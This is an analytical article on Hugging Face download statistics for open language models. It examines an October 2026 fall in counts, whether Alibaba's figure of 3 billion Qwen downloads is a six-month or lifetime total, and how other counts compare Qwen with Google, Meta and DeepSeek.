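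### The fall in October 2026

In October 2026 Nathan Lambert, a researcher who tracks the adoption of open models, observed that download rates for many leading language models had fallen by roughly 30%. He suggested that Hugging Face had slightly changed how it counts downloads.

A small change to the rule could easily have an effect that large. If Hugging Face stopped counting HEAD requests, programs that only check for a new version would no longer be counted, even if the number of people running the models stayed the same. Package registries have had similar shifts. In *Crates.io download counter*, users of the main registry for the Rust programming language discussed unexpected changes in their download numbers, and one of them found that the registry had begun filtering downloads differently.

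But the same fall could happen without any change at Hugging Face. A new version of a popular program might check the Hub less often, or a few large cloud companies might start keeping local copies. The statistics could also be faulty. When the all-time totals fell in June, a forum user listed possible causes, including the filtering of bots or of Hugging Face's own traffic, changes to query files, and errors in the system that adds up the counts. The user stressed that outsiders could not tell these causes apart, and noted that staff had confirmed a bug in both the 30-day and all-time figures in June 2025.

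Downloads fell by a similar amount across competing model families, which suggests a shared cause, such as the counting rule or the software that fetches the models. A loss of interest in open models would also lower downloads, but it fits this pattern less well. Developers who leave one model family usually move to another, so some leading models should have gained downloads while others lost them. Download counts for embedding models that month would help distinguish these explanations, since those models depend on the same counter but serve different users.

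Publishers could help settle the question with the request logs that Hugging Face sells. If requests in Alibaba's log for Qwen held steady in October while the public count dropped, the counting changed. If both fell, fewer requests were reaching the Hub, and Alibaba could use the log to check whether HEAD requests or actual transfers had declined.

Hugging Face acknowledged the fault in June, but only in reply to users who had noticed it. Its *Changelog* (2026) has entries for that month on a hardware filter and on accounts for automated systems, but none on download counts, even though the all-time totals were falling then. A lack of any announcement about October would therefore be weak evidence that the rule stayed the same.

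### How a new rule changes comparisons

If a new rule removed 30% of every model's downloads starting October 1, a publisher with a steady 100 million downloads a month would drop to 70 million in October, even if its models received as many requests as before. A monthly chart would show the full drop. A total for January to October would hide most of it, falling only from 1,000 million to 970 million. The 30-day figure would mix the two rules throughout October and fall a little each day, so the sudden rule change would look like a gradual decline.

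The effect would be larger for new models than for old ones. A model released in July that attracts 10 million requests a month would be credited with 30 million downloads in its first three months, while an equally popular one released in October would be credited with 21 million. Anyone comparing the two launches would wrongly conclude that the October model was less popular.

Comparisons between companies in the same period are more reliable, provided that the rule affects them equally. If Hugging Face had taken 30% off all its January-to-July totals, Qwen would have had about 1,432 million downloads and Google 293 million, and the ratio of Qwen's downloads to Google's would still be 4.9. If a filter for automated traffic removed 40% of Qwen's downloads and 20% of Google's, the ratio would fall to 3.7. If those percentages were reversed, it would rise to 6.5.

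A new rule would have to remove about 80% of Qwen's downloads and none of Google's to bring Qwen down to Google's level. Nothing in the published data suggests a difference in automated traffic nearly that large, though Hugging Face has not released the breakdown by publisher that would rule it out. Hugging Face's January-to-July totals also predate the fall that Lambert noticed, so the October change can't explain Qwen's lead in them.

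## What does Alibaba's figure of 3 billion include, and does it fit the Hugging Face count?

### Where the figure comes from

The figure of 3 billion reached the press on August 15, 2026, in Rai's Bloomberg story, which opens by reporting that Alibaba's open models had "more than 3 billion global downloads in the past six months". The next sentence cites Alibaba's emailed statement, but only for the number of Qwen models and derivatives. The story gives no source for the download total.

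eWeek and TNW both trace the 3 billion to the email. The Indian newspaper Business Standard reprinted Bloomberg's story as *Alibaba's Qwen AI models cross 3 billion downloads, overtake Meta, Google* (Rai, 2026), with a subheading that attributes both the total and the six-month period to Alibaba. Editors usually write subheadings, so this one is probably based on Bloomberg's opening sentence and not on the email itself. None of these accounts quotes Alibaba's sentence giving the number. Alibaba is almost certainly the source of the 3 billion, but "in the past six months" could be either its wording or Bloomberg's.

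Alibaba (2026) published the figure on August 20 in an article on its corporate website about its June-quarter results. It wrote that, to date, "the Qwen model series has been downloaded more than 3 billion times ...". A total "to date" goes back to the first release, which for Qwen's open models was in 2023. The article doesn't mention a six-month period.

Alibaba also filed its *Announcement of the June Quarter 2026 Results* (2026) with the Hong Kong stock exchange that day. The filing's section on models covers the release of Alibaba's largest Qwen3.8 model but gives no download total, which investors have to get from the company's publicity. The filing does include some usage figures, such as the 250 million people who had tried shopping through the Qwen app.

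The accounts differ on both the period and the platforms:

| Account | Period | Platforms |
|---|---|---|
| Rai, August 15 | "in the past six months" | "global" |
| CCPIT, from China Daily, August 16 | Cumulative | All platforms |
| eWeek, August 18 | Cumulative | Across platforms |
| Alibaba, August 20 | "To date" | "globally" |

Alibaba's article is the best evidence for the period the 3 billion figure covers, because Alibaba produced the figure itself. The article is less helpful on which platforms the figure includes, because "globally" describes where the downloaders are, not which websites they used.

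### Which platforms and models it covers

Alibaba's figure of 3 billion must include downloads from the Hub, since the Hub alone recorded about two thirds as many Qwen downloads in seven months. The China Daily article that CCPIT republished says the Hub count leaves out ModelScope, which implies that Alibaba's total includes it. Neither that article nor eWeek's lists the other platforms.

羊城派's *阿里千问下载量跃居全球第一，超越谷歌和Meta* (2026) (roughly, "Alibaba's Qwen takes first place in global downloads, passing Google and Meta") comes closest to listing what Alibaba's figure includes. The article, from a Chinese news app run by the Yangcheng Evening News, names the Hub, GitHub and ModelScope as the channels through which Alibaba released its Qwen3 models in 2025. GitHub is mainly for sharing code, and most model weights are too large for an ordinary repository there, so it would add little to the total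 unless Alibaba also counts people who copy Qwen's code.

ModelScope could add many more downloads. It had over 70,000 models and 16 million users at the end of June 2025, up from one million users in April 2023, according to Shanghai Municipal Government's *Alibaba Cloud ramps up efforts in open-source AI* (2025). Developers can switch to it easily. In vLLM, for example, a single setting makes the program fetch models from ModelScope instead of the Hub, so Alibaba rather than Hugging Face counts the download.

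Neither Alibaba's article nor the press accounts of its email give a breakdown by platform or a rule for counting downloads, including those on ModelScope. If ModelScope counted every file, rather than one file per fetch as the Hub does for most models, 100 million downloads of sixteen-file models could come from about 6 million fetches. If it counted each user once a day, it would record far fewer downloads from automated tests than the Hub does. A total that combines sites with different rules is hard to interpret, even if each site applies its own rule correctly.

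It isn't clear whether Alibaba's 3 billion downloads include Wan, its family of models for generating images and video. In September 2025 the company announced a combined total of more than 600 million downloads for Qwen and Wan. Alam Rakamy's *Alibaba Cloud Unveils Strategic Roadmaps for the Next Generation AI Innovations* reproduces that announcement. Rai attributes the 3 billion to "Alibaba Group Holding's open-weight models", which could include Wan. Alibaba's August article refers to "the Qwen model series", which suggests that the figure doesn't include Wan.

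Alibaba says it has released more than 460 Qwen models, and 羊城派 found about 458 on the Qwen team's public page on the Hub. The numbers are so close that Alibaba's looks like a count of Qwen's own repositories, excluding Wan and other people's copies. The figure of 3 billion downloads plausibly covers the same set of models, though Alibaba's article doesn't confirm this.

### If 3 billion is a six-month total

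The Hub recorded 2,045 million Qwen downloads from January to July. If Bloomberg's wording is right and the six months ended in July, other platforms must have supplied at least 955 million of the 3 billion downloads. That minimum assumes that the Hub had no Qwen downloads in January. If the Hub's downloads were instead spread evenly over the seven months, six months would account for 1,753 million. Other platforms would then have supplied 1,247 million, or about 208 million a month, which is 71% of the Hub's volume.

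ModelScope may be large enough for 208 million downloads a month, which is 13 for each of its 16 million users. The Hub's average of 292 million a month for Qwen is about 22 for each of the 13 million users that Hugging Face had in 2025. These per-user figures are rough, because many requests come from automated systems and people without accounts, and both sites have presumably grown. But they make it hard to dismiss the six-month reading just because ModelScope is less well known outside China.

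Alibaba's own earlier total is stronger evidence against reading the 3 billion as six months of downloads. In its article on the December quarter, Alibaba Cloud reported that Qwen had passed one billion cumulative downloads on Hugging Face alone by January 21, 2026. At the Hub's average rate for the year, Qwen would have had about 1.24 billion there by mid-February, the start of a six-month period ending in mid-August. Another 3 billion would bring the lifetime total to more than 4.2 billion, not counting downloads from ModelScope in earlier years.

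Yet on August 20 Alibaba gave the lifetime total as "more than 3 billion". Although that wording could technically cover 4.2 billion, Alibaba had publicized 300 million, 600 million and one billion downloads as it reached them, so it is very unlikely to have passed 4 billion without mentioning it.

The six-month reading is correct only if Alibaba misdescribed its own figure on August 20. That could happen, because whoever writes a results article may not have compiled the statistics. But China Daily and eWeek would then have made the same mistake before Alibaba's article came out. An error in one sentence of Bloomberg's story is a simpler explanation.

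Alibaba's announced total rose from one billion on January 21 to 3 billion on August 15, so Qwen gained about 2 billion downloads in a little under seven months. If the email mentioned both the new total and its recent growth, someone could easily have combined them mistakenly into "3 billion in the past six months". Without the email's text, this is a guess.

### If 3 billion is a lifetime total

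On this reading, the 955 million downloads beyond the Hub's count for 2026 must include all Hub downloads before 2026, those in the first half of August, and all downloads from other platforms since 2023. That is a lot for 955 million to cover, and we can use Alibaba's earlier announcements to check whether it is plausible.

| Date | Announced total | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Spring 2025 | 300 million | Qwen, platforms not stated |
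| September 2025 | More than 600 million | Qwen and Wan, platforms not stated |
| January 13, 2026 | 700 million | Qwen on the Hub |
| January 21, 2026 | More than 1 billion | Qwen on the Hub |
| August 20, 2026 | More than 3 billion | Qwen "globally" |

The first total comes from 羊城派, which dates it to the release of Qwen3. Fintech News Hong Kong also reported the September total. Xinhua attributes the 700 million figure to the Qwen team.

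If we set aside the 700 million, the totals imply that downloads accelerated. Alibaba's models gained about 60 million downloads a month between spring and September 2025, about 100 million a month from then until January 21, and about 295 million a month from January 21 to mid-August. Hugging Face counted an average of 292 million Qwen downloads a month from January to July.

The last two numbers are close, even though one comes from Alibaba's announcements and the other from Hugging Face. They could both be correct without matching, because Alibaba rounds its totals down to a milestone and those totals may cover different platforms. Still, the closeness is what one would expect if the 3 billion is a lifetime total made up mostly of Hub downloads. If it covers only six months, it requires an average of 500 million downloads a month.

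The table below estimates each part of the 3 billion separately. It starts from each January total and assumes that the Hub's downloads held steady at 9.6 million a day in 2026, including the first two weeks of August.

| Part of the total | Starting from 1 billion on January 21 | Starting from 700 million on January 13 |
|---|---|---|
| Hub, before 2026 | 797 million | 575 million |
| Hub, January to July 2026 | 2,045 million | 2,045 million |
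| Hub, August 1 to 14 | 135 million | 135 million |
| Needed from all other platforms | 23 million | 245 million |
| Total | 3,000 million | 3,000 million |

Either way, Alibaba's figure is consistent with a lifetime total, since Qwen's lifetime downloads on the Hub alone come to between 2.75 and 2.98 billion. Alibaba's figure differs from Hugging Face's mostly because the two cover different periods. Qwen's Hub downloads from before 2026 account for 60% to 83% of the gap, although several news stories attribute it to ModelScope.

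The steady download rate is the weakest assumption, but it does not affect the total very much. If downloads were still climbing in January, the first three weeks of the year had fewer than average, so more of the one billion came before 2026. At the extreme, with no downloads in those three weeks, the Hub's lifetime total at the end of July would be 3,045 million instead of 2,842 million. If January's download rate was twice the average, the total would be about 2,640 million.

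### One billion or 700 million?

The two January totals for Qwen downloads on the Hub, 700 million and one billion, don't fit together. They are eight days apart, so Qwen would have needed about 37 million downloads a day to get from one to the other, almost four times its average for the year. At the average rate, it would have gained only 77 million.

The 700 million figure was most likely already out of date when Xinhua reported it, even though the story says "as of this month". The counts of derivative models in the same announcements suggest this. Alibaba claimed more than 170,000 derivatives in September and, according to Xinhua, more than 180,000 on January 13. A little over a week later, KrASIA's *Qwen tops global open-source models* reported more than 200,000, with about 200 new ones a day. At that rate, eight days would add 1,600 derivatives, not 20,000, and Alibaba would have passed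 from September's 170,000 to 180,000 around the middle of November.

If downloads had risen steadily from 600 million in late September to one billion on January 21, they would have passed 700 million in late October, or somewhat later if growth was speeding up. Both of Xinhua's numbers therefore look more like figures from autumn 2025 than from January 2026, so the one billion is the better starting point and the first column of estimates is more reliable.

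Alibaba may also have changed what it counted. KrASIA credits the one billion to Hugging Face, and a count that included other people's copies of Qwen would be much higher than one for Qwen's own repositories. But Alibaba could not have kept including copies until August. Based on the copies' share of downloads in September, the Hub's January-to-July total for Qwen with copies would be about 3.3 billion. Adding the downloads from January 21 onward to the one billion would give Qwen about 4 billion by the end of July. The announced total of more than 3 billion fits a count without copies much better.

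### How much ModelScope could have added

The better of the two estimates leaves only 23 million downloads, less than 1% of the total, for all platforms other than the Hub. This seems very low, since one of those platforms is Alibaba's own site, which has 16 million users.

But 23 million is the least the other platforms could have supplied, because Alibaba's figure is *more than* 3 billion, and companies tend to quote the last round number they passed. If the true total was 3.4 billion, the other platforms supplied about 420 million, and if it was just under 4 billion, they supplied about one billion. The higher the total, the stranger it would be for Alibaba not to announce it, so a few hundred million seems more plausible than a billion.

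The 3 billion could also cover only the Hub. Alibaba specified Hugging Face when it announced one billion downloads, and by mid-August the same count would have been about 2.98 billion, so slightly higher downloads in August would have pushed it past 3 billion. In that case, "across platforms" would be a mistake by the press or by whoever wrote the email. But China Daily explicitly contrasts the 3 billion with a Hub count that excludes ModelScope, and that wording deserves more weight than a close match between two rounded numbers.

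Subtracting the Hub's estimated share from Alibaba's total leaves 23 million downloads for ModelScope and all the other sites, but the possible errors are too large for this remainder to show what the total includes. In June, a fault cut three models' counts on the Hub by 3.6% to 10.4%. If Alibaba adds up the Hub's public all-time counts, a similar fault could change a total of 3 billion by 108 to 312 million.

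Alibaba has both ModelScope's total for Qwen and the Hub's, and could answer the question by publishing them together. Until it does, the lifetime reading shows that Alibaba's claim is compatible with Hugging Face's count, but doesn't confirm the part that only Alibaba can measure.

### How news stories merged the two figures

Rai's Bloomberg story sets Alibaba's 3 billion beside Hugging Face's totals for Google and Meta but never mentions Hugging Face's total for Qwen, so a reader who has only that story can't compare Hugging Face's totals for all three. Rai also cites the Hugging Face report for the view that much of open AI now rests on Qwen, and gives Alibaba's own download data as the reason. That makes it look as if Hugging Face had examined and endorsed Alibaba's number.

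Some journalists mistakenly attributed the 3 billion figure to Hugging Face. A Korean news story, *구글·메타 제쳤다"⋯中 알리바바 AI '큐웬', 6개월 만에 다운로드 30억회 돌파* (설, 2026), cites Bloomberg and reports that Hugging Face's own document put Qwen above 3 billion downloads. It then compares this figure with the Hub totals for Google and Meta. Zhang made the same mistake in the Global Times. The Hugging Face report's figure for Qwen is about a third lower.

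Open Source For You's *Alibaba’s Qwen Surpasses 3 Billion Downloads Globally* says Qwen passed 3 billion "cumulative downloads over six months" and overtook Meta and Google "on Hugging Face as of 14 August 2026". That sentence combines Bloomberg's period, Alibaba's total, and the Hub report's platform and date. "Cumulative" and "over six months" are also hard to reconcile, since a cumulative total normally starts with the first release. 羊城派 combines them in the same way, but it also reports 300 million downloads as of Qwen3's release, so the six-month total and the lifetime total can't both be 3 billion.

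Headlines simplified the comparison further. PYMNTS's *Alibaba Overtakes Google and Meta With 3 Billion AI Model Downloads* (2026) compares the three companies using a single number, which the site's summary describes as downloads "in the last six months". "Overtakes" is also misleading, at least for Meta, because Qwen had already passed Llama in cumulative Hub downloads by October 2025, ten months before these headlines, according to Xinhua.

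The error favors Alibaba because its total includes downloads from several years and several platforms, while the totals for Google and Meta cover seven months on one platform. Using 3 billion in place of the Hub's 2,045 million makes Qwen's downloads look 47% larger relative to each rival's, but doesn't change the ranking. Qwen's share of the three publishers' combined downloads is 76% by Hugging Face's count and 82% with Alibaba's figure.

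A correct comparison uses the same source for all three. On the Hub, Qwen has 2,045 million downloads, Google has 418 million and Meta has 227 million. Using Alibaba's figure of 3 billion instead would require lifetime totals across platforms for Google and Meta. Google's total would include years of earlier Hub downloads as well as downloads from Kaggle, which Google owns.

Some accounts did distinguish between the two figures. CCPIT and eWeek give both for Qwen and point out that Hugging Face's count excludes downloads from other platforms. *Qwen обошла модели Meta и Google по загрузкам* (Darth Sahara, 2026), published on a Russian technology site, does the same and names ModelScope as one of the platforms excluded.

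Even careful accounts tend to overlook the period each total covers. TNW reports in its headline that Qwen leads "by a smaller margin than Alibaba says", and treats the gap between the two totals as a sign that Alibaba's number goes beyond what Hugging Face recorded. But Hugging Face's count of 2,045 million excludes downloads before January 2026, including most of the one billion that Alibaba had reported on the Hub by January 21. TNW also calls Alibaba's figure "about a third larger" than the Hub's, and Darth Sahara, who lists TNW as a source, repeats this. Alibaba's figure is 47% larger. The Hub's figure is about a third *smaller* than Alibaba's, which is probably what TNW meant.

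## Do other counts show the same lead?

Qwen also leads Google and Meta in most counts of Hub downloads by other researchers, who used their own lists of models, filters and dates. But its lead over Meta's models ranges from about 1.5 to 1 up to 13.5 to 1, and in one count of downloads since 2020 Google is ahead of Qwen.

### A count limited to language models

*The ATOM Report* (Lambert and Brand, 2026) tracks about 1,500 of the main open language models. Nathan Lambert, the researcher who noticed the October fall in downloads, works with Florian Brand at Interconnects, which publishes data and analysis on open models. They released the report in April 2026 and revised it in May.

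Lambert and Brand's list is for models that produce text, so it leaves out image generators and embedding models such as all-MiniLM-L6-v2. They argue that small specialized models can dominate download numbers while having little effect on technical progress. Models under 1 billion parameters have most of the downloads on the Hub as a whole, but with those exclusions, the largest group on their list is models of 7 to 9 billion parameters, with 33.8% of downloads.

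Hugging Face supplied monthly download histories for six publishers, including Qwen, Google and Meta's Llama, from November 2023 to July 10, 2025. Since July 2025, the researchers' own program has saved every public model's all-time download total each day.

Lambert and Brand removed unusual spikes from the data before August 2025 but did not filter the data after that. Their test uses the interquartile range, which is the spread of the middle half of a model's daily counts. Suppose that middle half runs from 10,000 to 14,000 downloads, a range of 4,000. With their multiplier of 2.5, the usual form of the test would flag any day above 24,000, such as a day when one misconfigured server requested the model 300,000 times.

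The report supports the ATOM Project, which argues for more investment in open language models, and a large Chinese lead helps that argument. But the list of models is public and the download numbers come from Hugging Face, so a skeptic can redo the count.

By the beginning of March 2026, Qwen had 942.1 million cumulative downloads on this count and Llama had 476.0 million, a lead of about 2 to 1. Qwen had passed Llama only six months earlier, with 325.4 million against 323.7 million. In those six months Qwen added 617 million downloads and Llama added 152 million, a lead of about 4 to 1.

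In February 2026 Qwen had 153.6 million downloads, more than double the 71.2 million of eight other leading developers combined. Google doesn't seem to be one of the eight, since it isn't on Lambert and Brand's list for the same comparison in December. Adding the August report's average of 60 million a month for Google brings the others to about 131 million, still below Qwen. In December, however, Qwen had 87.5 million against the others' 61.3 million, so adding Google's 60 million would put them ahead. Alibaba released Qwen3.5 in February, which probably raised Qwen's total that month.

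### Why 942 million and 2,045 million can both be right

Lambert and Brand counted 942 million Qwen downloads over 28 months, less than half of what Hugging Face counted over seven months. The main reason is that the two periods overlap only in January and February 2026. At the August report's average rate, about 1,461 million of its 2,045 million downloads came between March and July, after Lambert and Brand's count ends.

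Lambert and Brand's selection of models explains some of the rest. Alibaba announced one billion Qwen downloads on the Hub by January 21, 2026, but Lambert and Brand counted only about 789 million by the beginning of February. Their method therefore leaves out at least a fifth of the downloads Alibaba counted, presumably including those of Qwen's embedding models. The spike filter can explain only part of this gap, because about two thirds of their Qwen total comes from months they didn't filter.

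If their list covers four fifths of Qwen's downloads, the February total would be about 192 million, and the other six months of the August report would need to average 309 million. That seems plausible, because MoClaw found 399 million downloads under Qwen's account in the 30 days to late April.

Two other totals in the ATOM Report are easy to confuse with figures given here, but neither is related to the August counts. The report puts cumulative downloads for *all* the tracked models at 2.04 billion by March 2026, close to Hugging Face's 2,045 million for Qwen alone. Its description of its methods gives a total of over 3 billion, which is similar to Alibaba's figure. The larger number may be the total before filtering, but Lambert and Brand don't explain the difference.

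### Qwen's lead comes from small models

The revised report also lists the ten most downloaded models in each of seven size classes as of May 23, 2026. Adding up the models that Qwen and Meta published themselves gives these totals:

| Parameters | Qwen models in the top ten | Their downloads | Llama models in the top ten | Their downloads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 1 billion | 4 | 186 million | 0 | – |
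| 1–5 billion | 7 | 681 million | 3 | 163 million |
| 7–9 billion | 4 | 292 million | 4 | 268 million |
| 10–50 billion | 4 | 111 million | 2 | 33 million |
| 50–100 billion | 3 | 28 million | 5 | 48 million |
| 100–250 billion | 4 | 15 million | 0 | – |
| Over 250 billion | 1 | 4 million | 2 | 25 million |
| All classes | 27 | 1,317 million | 16 | 537 million |

About two thirds of the Qwen downloads in this table are for models under 5 billion parameters. Qwen and Llama are almost level at 7 to 9 billion parameters, and above 50 billion, Llama leads with 72 million downloads to Qwen's 47 million. These are lifetime totals, which favor Llama because many of its models are older.

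Lambert and Brand write that Qwen has a significant lead in every size class except models above 250 billion parameters. DeepSeek has 47% of the downloads in that class. But their May list suggests that Qwen also trails in the class below. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b alone has 37.8 million downloads, while the four Qwen models in that class's top ten have 15 million combined. Qwen would need at least seven other models of that size to close the gap, since each must have fewer downloads than the tenth model's 3.5 million.

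The May figures are probably the Hub's raw all-time totals, without the spike filter. Llama as a whole had 476 million filtered downloads in March and was gaining about 25 million a month, which would bring it to roughly 545 million by late May. Sixteen models are unlikely to account for 537 million of those, because Meta has published many others. The May ratio of about 2.5 to 1 therefore isn't directly comparable with March's 2 to 1.

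The result doesn't seem to depend on which language models are on the list. Interconnects' *8 plots that explain the state of open models* used an earlier edition of the data, covering 1,152 models, and also showed China ahead on every measure of adoption. Interconnects' *Open Models Dashboard* continues the count with daily updates for the United States, China and the European Union. The fault that lowered some of the Hub's all-time counts in June and the October fall can both affect comparisons between the dashboard's later numbers and the March totals.

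### The lead over Meta grew quickly

The Stochastic Parrot's figures also cover language models, but they include other people's copies of them. In these figures, Qwen's share of downloads rose from 7% in July 2024 to 29% in September 2025 and 51% in September 2026.

Meta's monthly downloads fell from 50.7 million in September 2025 to 40.8 million a year later, while the total for all tracked language models grew 2.8-fold. These figures imply that Qwen's monthly downloads rose from about 92 million (1.8 times Meta's) to about 452 million (11 times Meta's) over the same year.

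Lambert and Brand's figures fit this trend. They show Qwen gaining four times as many downloads as Llama between September 2025 and the end of February 2026. The August report's ratio of 9 to 1 for January to July also fits. MoClaw's April ratio of 13.5 to 1 is the highest, but it covers only the meta-llama account and one 30-day period.

The lead grew much more because Qwen's downloads rose than because Meta's fell. Llama gained about 25 million downloads a month in the half year to March, and MoClaw found 29.6 million for meta-llama in April. The August report's average for Meta is 32 million. These three counts use different rules but put Meta's main models in a fairly narrow range, while Qwen's monthly figure went from under 100 million to several hundred million. The similar Meta figures also make it more likely that Llama accounts for most of the August report's total for Meta.

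### One download per user per day

A later version of *Economies of Open Intelligence*, the study that gave the earlier count of unique downloads, uses a larger dataset of 851,000 models and 2.2 billion downloads between June 2020 and August 2025. That total covers nearly the entire Hub over five years, but it is only 8% higher than the August report's figure for Qwen over seven months.

The counts differ because Hugging Face prepared the researchers' data with an internal system that counted at most one download per user, per model, per day. The August report's totals must include repeat downloads, because they are in line with the Hub's ordinary public counts, such as MoClaw's.

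Under the one-a-day rule, an automated test that fetches a model 200 times a day adds 365 downloads a year instead of 73,000. A person whose program checks the Hub once a day on 250 days of the year adds 250 under either count. The rule therefore reduces the test's downloads from the equivalent of 292 such people to about one and a half.

The Hub's total by the ordinary count was about 45 billion on October 1, 2025, roughly 20 times the study's 2.2 billion. If repeats inflated Qwen's 2,045 million to the same degree, the stricter rule would reduce it to about 100 million. Qwen's true ratio could be higher or lower than 20, but the estimate shows why Qwen's total and the study's total are close only by chance.

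The researchers also dropped models with fewer than 200 downloads, which made up more than half of the Hub's 1.88 million models but only 2.4% of downloads.

Another rule affects the rankings much more. For their main results, the researchers counted only downloads made within a year of a model's creation, because old software keeps requesting old models that nobody really uses. For example, vLLM's automated tests download OPT-125M, a small Meta model, though few people use it for anything else. Without the one-year limit, BERT and other older models make up a much larger share of the later data.

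With both rules in place, Qwen is not among the ten most downloaded developers for the whole period. Google is first with 6.5% of downloads, Meta's facebook account is fifth with 4.6%, and the tenth developer has 2.3%. Google therefore had at least 2.8 times as many downloads as Qwen. This isn't surprising, because the period starts three years before Alibaba released its first open Qwen models.

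The ranking for models created between August 2024 and August 2025 is more relevant to the August report:

| Account | Share of downloads |
|---|---|
| lmstudio-community | 16.4% |
| deepseek-ai | 9.6% |
| comfy | 5.4% |
| Qwen | 4.6% |
| Tenth-ranked account | 2.2% |

No Google or Meta account is in the top ten, so Qwen had at least twice the share of any of their accounts. But Qwen had less than half of DeepSeek's share. The first account in the table, lmstudio-community, republishes other developers' models in formats for running on personal computers, so some of its downloads are of Qwen models.

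This study differs most from the others in placing Qwen behind DeepSeek. Lambert and Brand counted 325 million downloads for Qwen by the beginning of September 2025, and only 128 million for DeepSeek four months later. Their count includes older Qwen models that this study leaves out, but repeated requests are still a likely cause of the disagreement. DeepSeek's best-known models are huge, and few automated tests would download hundreds of gigabytes many times a day. Qwen has many small models that suit such tests.

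Removing repeats from the August report would therefore probably narrow Qwen's lead over DeepSeek. The effect on its lead over Google and Meta is harder to predict, because both also publish small models that automated systems use.

The one-year limit would favor Qwen over Meta. If Hugging Face had applied it to January to July 2026, no downloads of Llama 3.1, released in July 2024, would have counted. Llama 4 came out in April 2025, so its downloads would have stopped counting in April 2026. Qwen would have lost its popular 2.5 series, released in September 2024, but kept most or all of the downloads of its newer models. The limit is a sensible way to filter out forgotten software, but it would also exclude downloads by people who deliberately keep using an older Llama.

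### The study's public dashboard gives larger numbers

The researchers also run a public dashboard whose figures can seem to contradict their paper. The Decoder's *China wins the open model race* reports 2.7 billion downloads for Chinese models and 1.7 billion for American ones. A Chinese share of 44.2% implies a total of about 6.1 billion, nearly three times the paper's total, even though the dashboard covers only popular new models.

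These numbers almost certainly come from the dashboard, which uses the Hub's public counts and so includes repeated requests. The paper describes the dashboard's results as "slightly different", but some differ a lot. In the paper, China has 17.1% of downloads of models from the latest year, rather than 44.2%.

Besides repeated requests, the difference may come from how each count credits copied or adapted models. Unaffiliated users and international or online groups together have 57.6% of recent downloads in the paper, but only 21.1% in The Decoder's figures. Many of those accounts republish or adapt other developers' models. If the dashboard credits these versions to the original developers, that alone would move a large share of downloads to China and the United States.

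According to AI World, people downloaded the smaller Qwen2.5 models more than 750 million times in 2025, and Llama 3.1 and 3.2 more than 500 million times. That gives Qwen a lead of about 1.5 to 1, though the comparison leaves out Qwen3 and counts only downloads in the first year after a model's release.

### Shares by country

Hugging Face's spring report put the share of Chinese models together at 41% of downloads over the previous year, more than any other country's. *China is winning the open source AI race*, a summary on the developer news site daily.dev, gives the American share as 36.5% and the period as February 2025 through February 2026.

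Over nearly the same twelve months, Lambert and Brand's totals show cumulative downloads rising from 97 million to 1.15 billion for Chinese models, from 177 million to 723 million for American models and from 65 million to 163 million for European models. Chinese models received about 62% of the downloads added during the year, and American models about 32%.

| Source | Models and period | China | United States | China's lead |
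|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Economies of Open Intelligence* | Models created August 2024 to August 2025, repeats removed | 17.1% | 15.8% | 1.1 to 1 |
| Hugging Face and daily.dev | The Hub, February 2025 to February 2026 | 41% | 36.5% | 1.1 to 1 |
| The Decoder | Popular new models, 2025 | 44.2% | 27.9% | 1.6 to 1 |
| Lambert and Brand | Main language models, March 2025 to February 2026 | 62% | 32% | 1.9 to 1 |

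China is ahead in all four rows, and its lead is largest in Lambert and Brand's count, which covers only language models. Many of the older embedding and classification models that programs still download every day, including BERT, are American. They raise the American share in Hugging Face's figures but are not in Lambert and Brand's list.

China's lead also depends heavily on one company, Alibaba. Its Qwen models had 942 million downloads, 82% of the Chinese total by Lambert and Brand's count. The other Chinese developers together had about 208 million, well below the American total.

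The autumn report of November 30 offers less to compare. 凤凰网's account of it, *Hugging Face报告：中国模型领跑全球开源AI* (2026), mostly ranks models by likes, which users give on a model's page. It gives download totals for only two language models, Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Lightning (2.44 million) and Meta's Muse-Glimmer-30B (1.25 million). The Llama account was getting about 30 million downloads a month in spring, so Meta's newest model has not yet added much to the company's total.

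### Lifetime totals for the three companies

A fair comparison with Alibaba's 3 billion would need lifetime totals for Llama and Gemma that treat copies and adapted versions the same way. Alibaba's figure probably covers only Qwen's own repositories, so a rival's total would be inflated by comparison if it included versions adapted by others.

The sixteen Llama models in the May list's top tens had 537 million Hub downloads on May 23. At about 30 million a month, they would have reached roughly 620 million by mid-August. Alibaba's 3 billion is about 4.8 times that. Its real lifetime lead on the Hub is probably smaller, because Meta has other Llama models and some of Alibaba's downloads came from other platforms.

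That is far below the 13 to 1 the figures in Fortune imply. It is also below the August report's 9 to 1, because Llama built up many of its downloads before Qwen became popular. Extending the estimate to all platforms would require knowing how many people get Llama elsewhere.

The May list is too short to support a similar estimate for Google. Only three Google models are in the top tens, with 71 million downloads in total, and Gemma's other models could add many more.

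### Which results hold in every count

Every count that covers only 2025 or later puts Qwen ahead of the Google and Meta models it includes. China is ahead of the United States in all four sets of recent country shares. The counts that span different dates all show that Qwen's lead over Meta was much larger in 2026 than in 2025.

The other counts give weaker support for the size of the lead. The August report's ratio of 9 to 1 over Meta is reasonable for ordinary downloads in the first seven months of 2026, but it doesn't apply to lifetime downloads or to large models. Its ratio of 4.9 to 1 over Google has less support, because few of the other counts measure Google's models separately and the ratio depends heavily on Google's older models. Qwen also doesn't lead every count, since DeepSeek was ahead of it among new models once Hugging Face removed repeated requests.

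| Source | Platforms | Models | Period | Qwen's lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The August report | The Hub | Qwen, Google and Meta, probably without many older Google models | January to July 2026 | 4.9 to 1 over Google, 9.0 to 1 over Meta |
| Alibaba | The Hub and probably others | Qwen | 2023 to August 2026 | No rivals counted |
| MoClaw | The Hub | The 1,000 most downloaded models, by account | 30 days to April 29, 2026 | 3.8 to 1 over google, 13.5 to 1 over meta-llama |
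| Lambert and Brand | The Hub | About 1,500 language models | November 2023 to February 2026 | 2.0 to 1 over Llama |
| Lambert and Brand | The Hub | The same models | September 2025 to February 2026 | 4.0 to 1 over Llama |
| The Stochastic Parrot | The Hub | Language models, including copies | September 2026 | 11 to 1 over Meta |
| AI World | The Hub | Small Qwen2.5 models, Llama 3.1 and 3.2 | 2025 | About 1.5 to 1 over Llama |
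| *Economies of Open Intelligence* | The Hub | 851,000 models, repeats removed | June 2020 to August 2025 | None; Google ahead by at least 2.8 to 1 |
| *Economies of Open Intelligence* | The Hub | Models under a year old, repeats removed | August 2024 to August 2025 | At least 2 to 1 over any Google or Meta account |

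## What do downloads show about how much a model is used?

Hugging Face warned in the August report that activity on the Hub does not measure API use, private deployments or overall market share, according to The AI Wire. Calculating market share would require a count of all AI model use, including models that companies run on their own servers, and nobody has that count.

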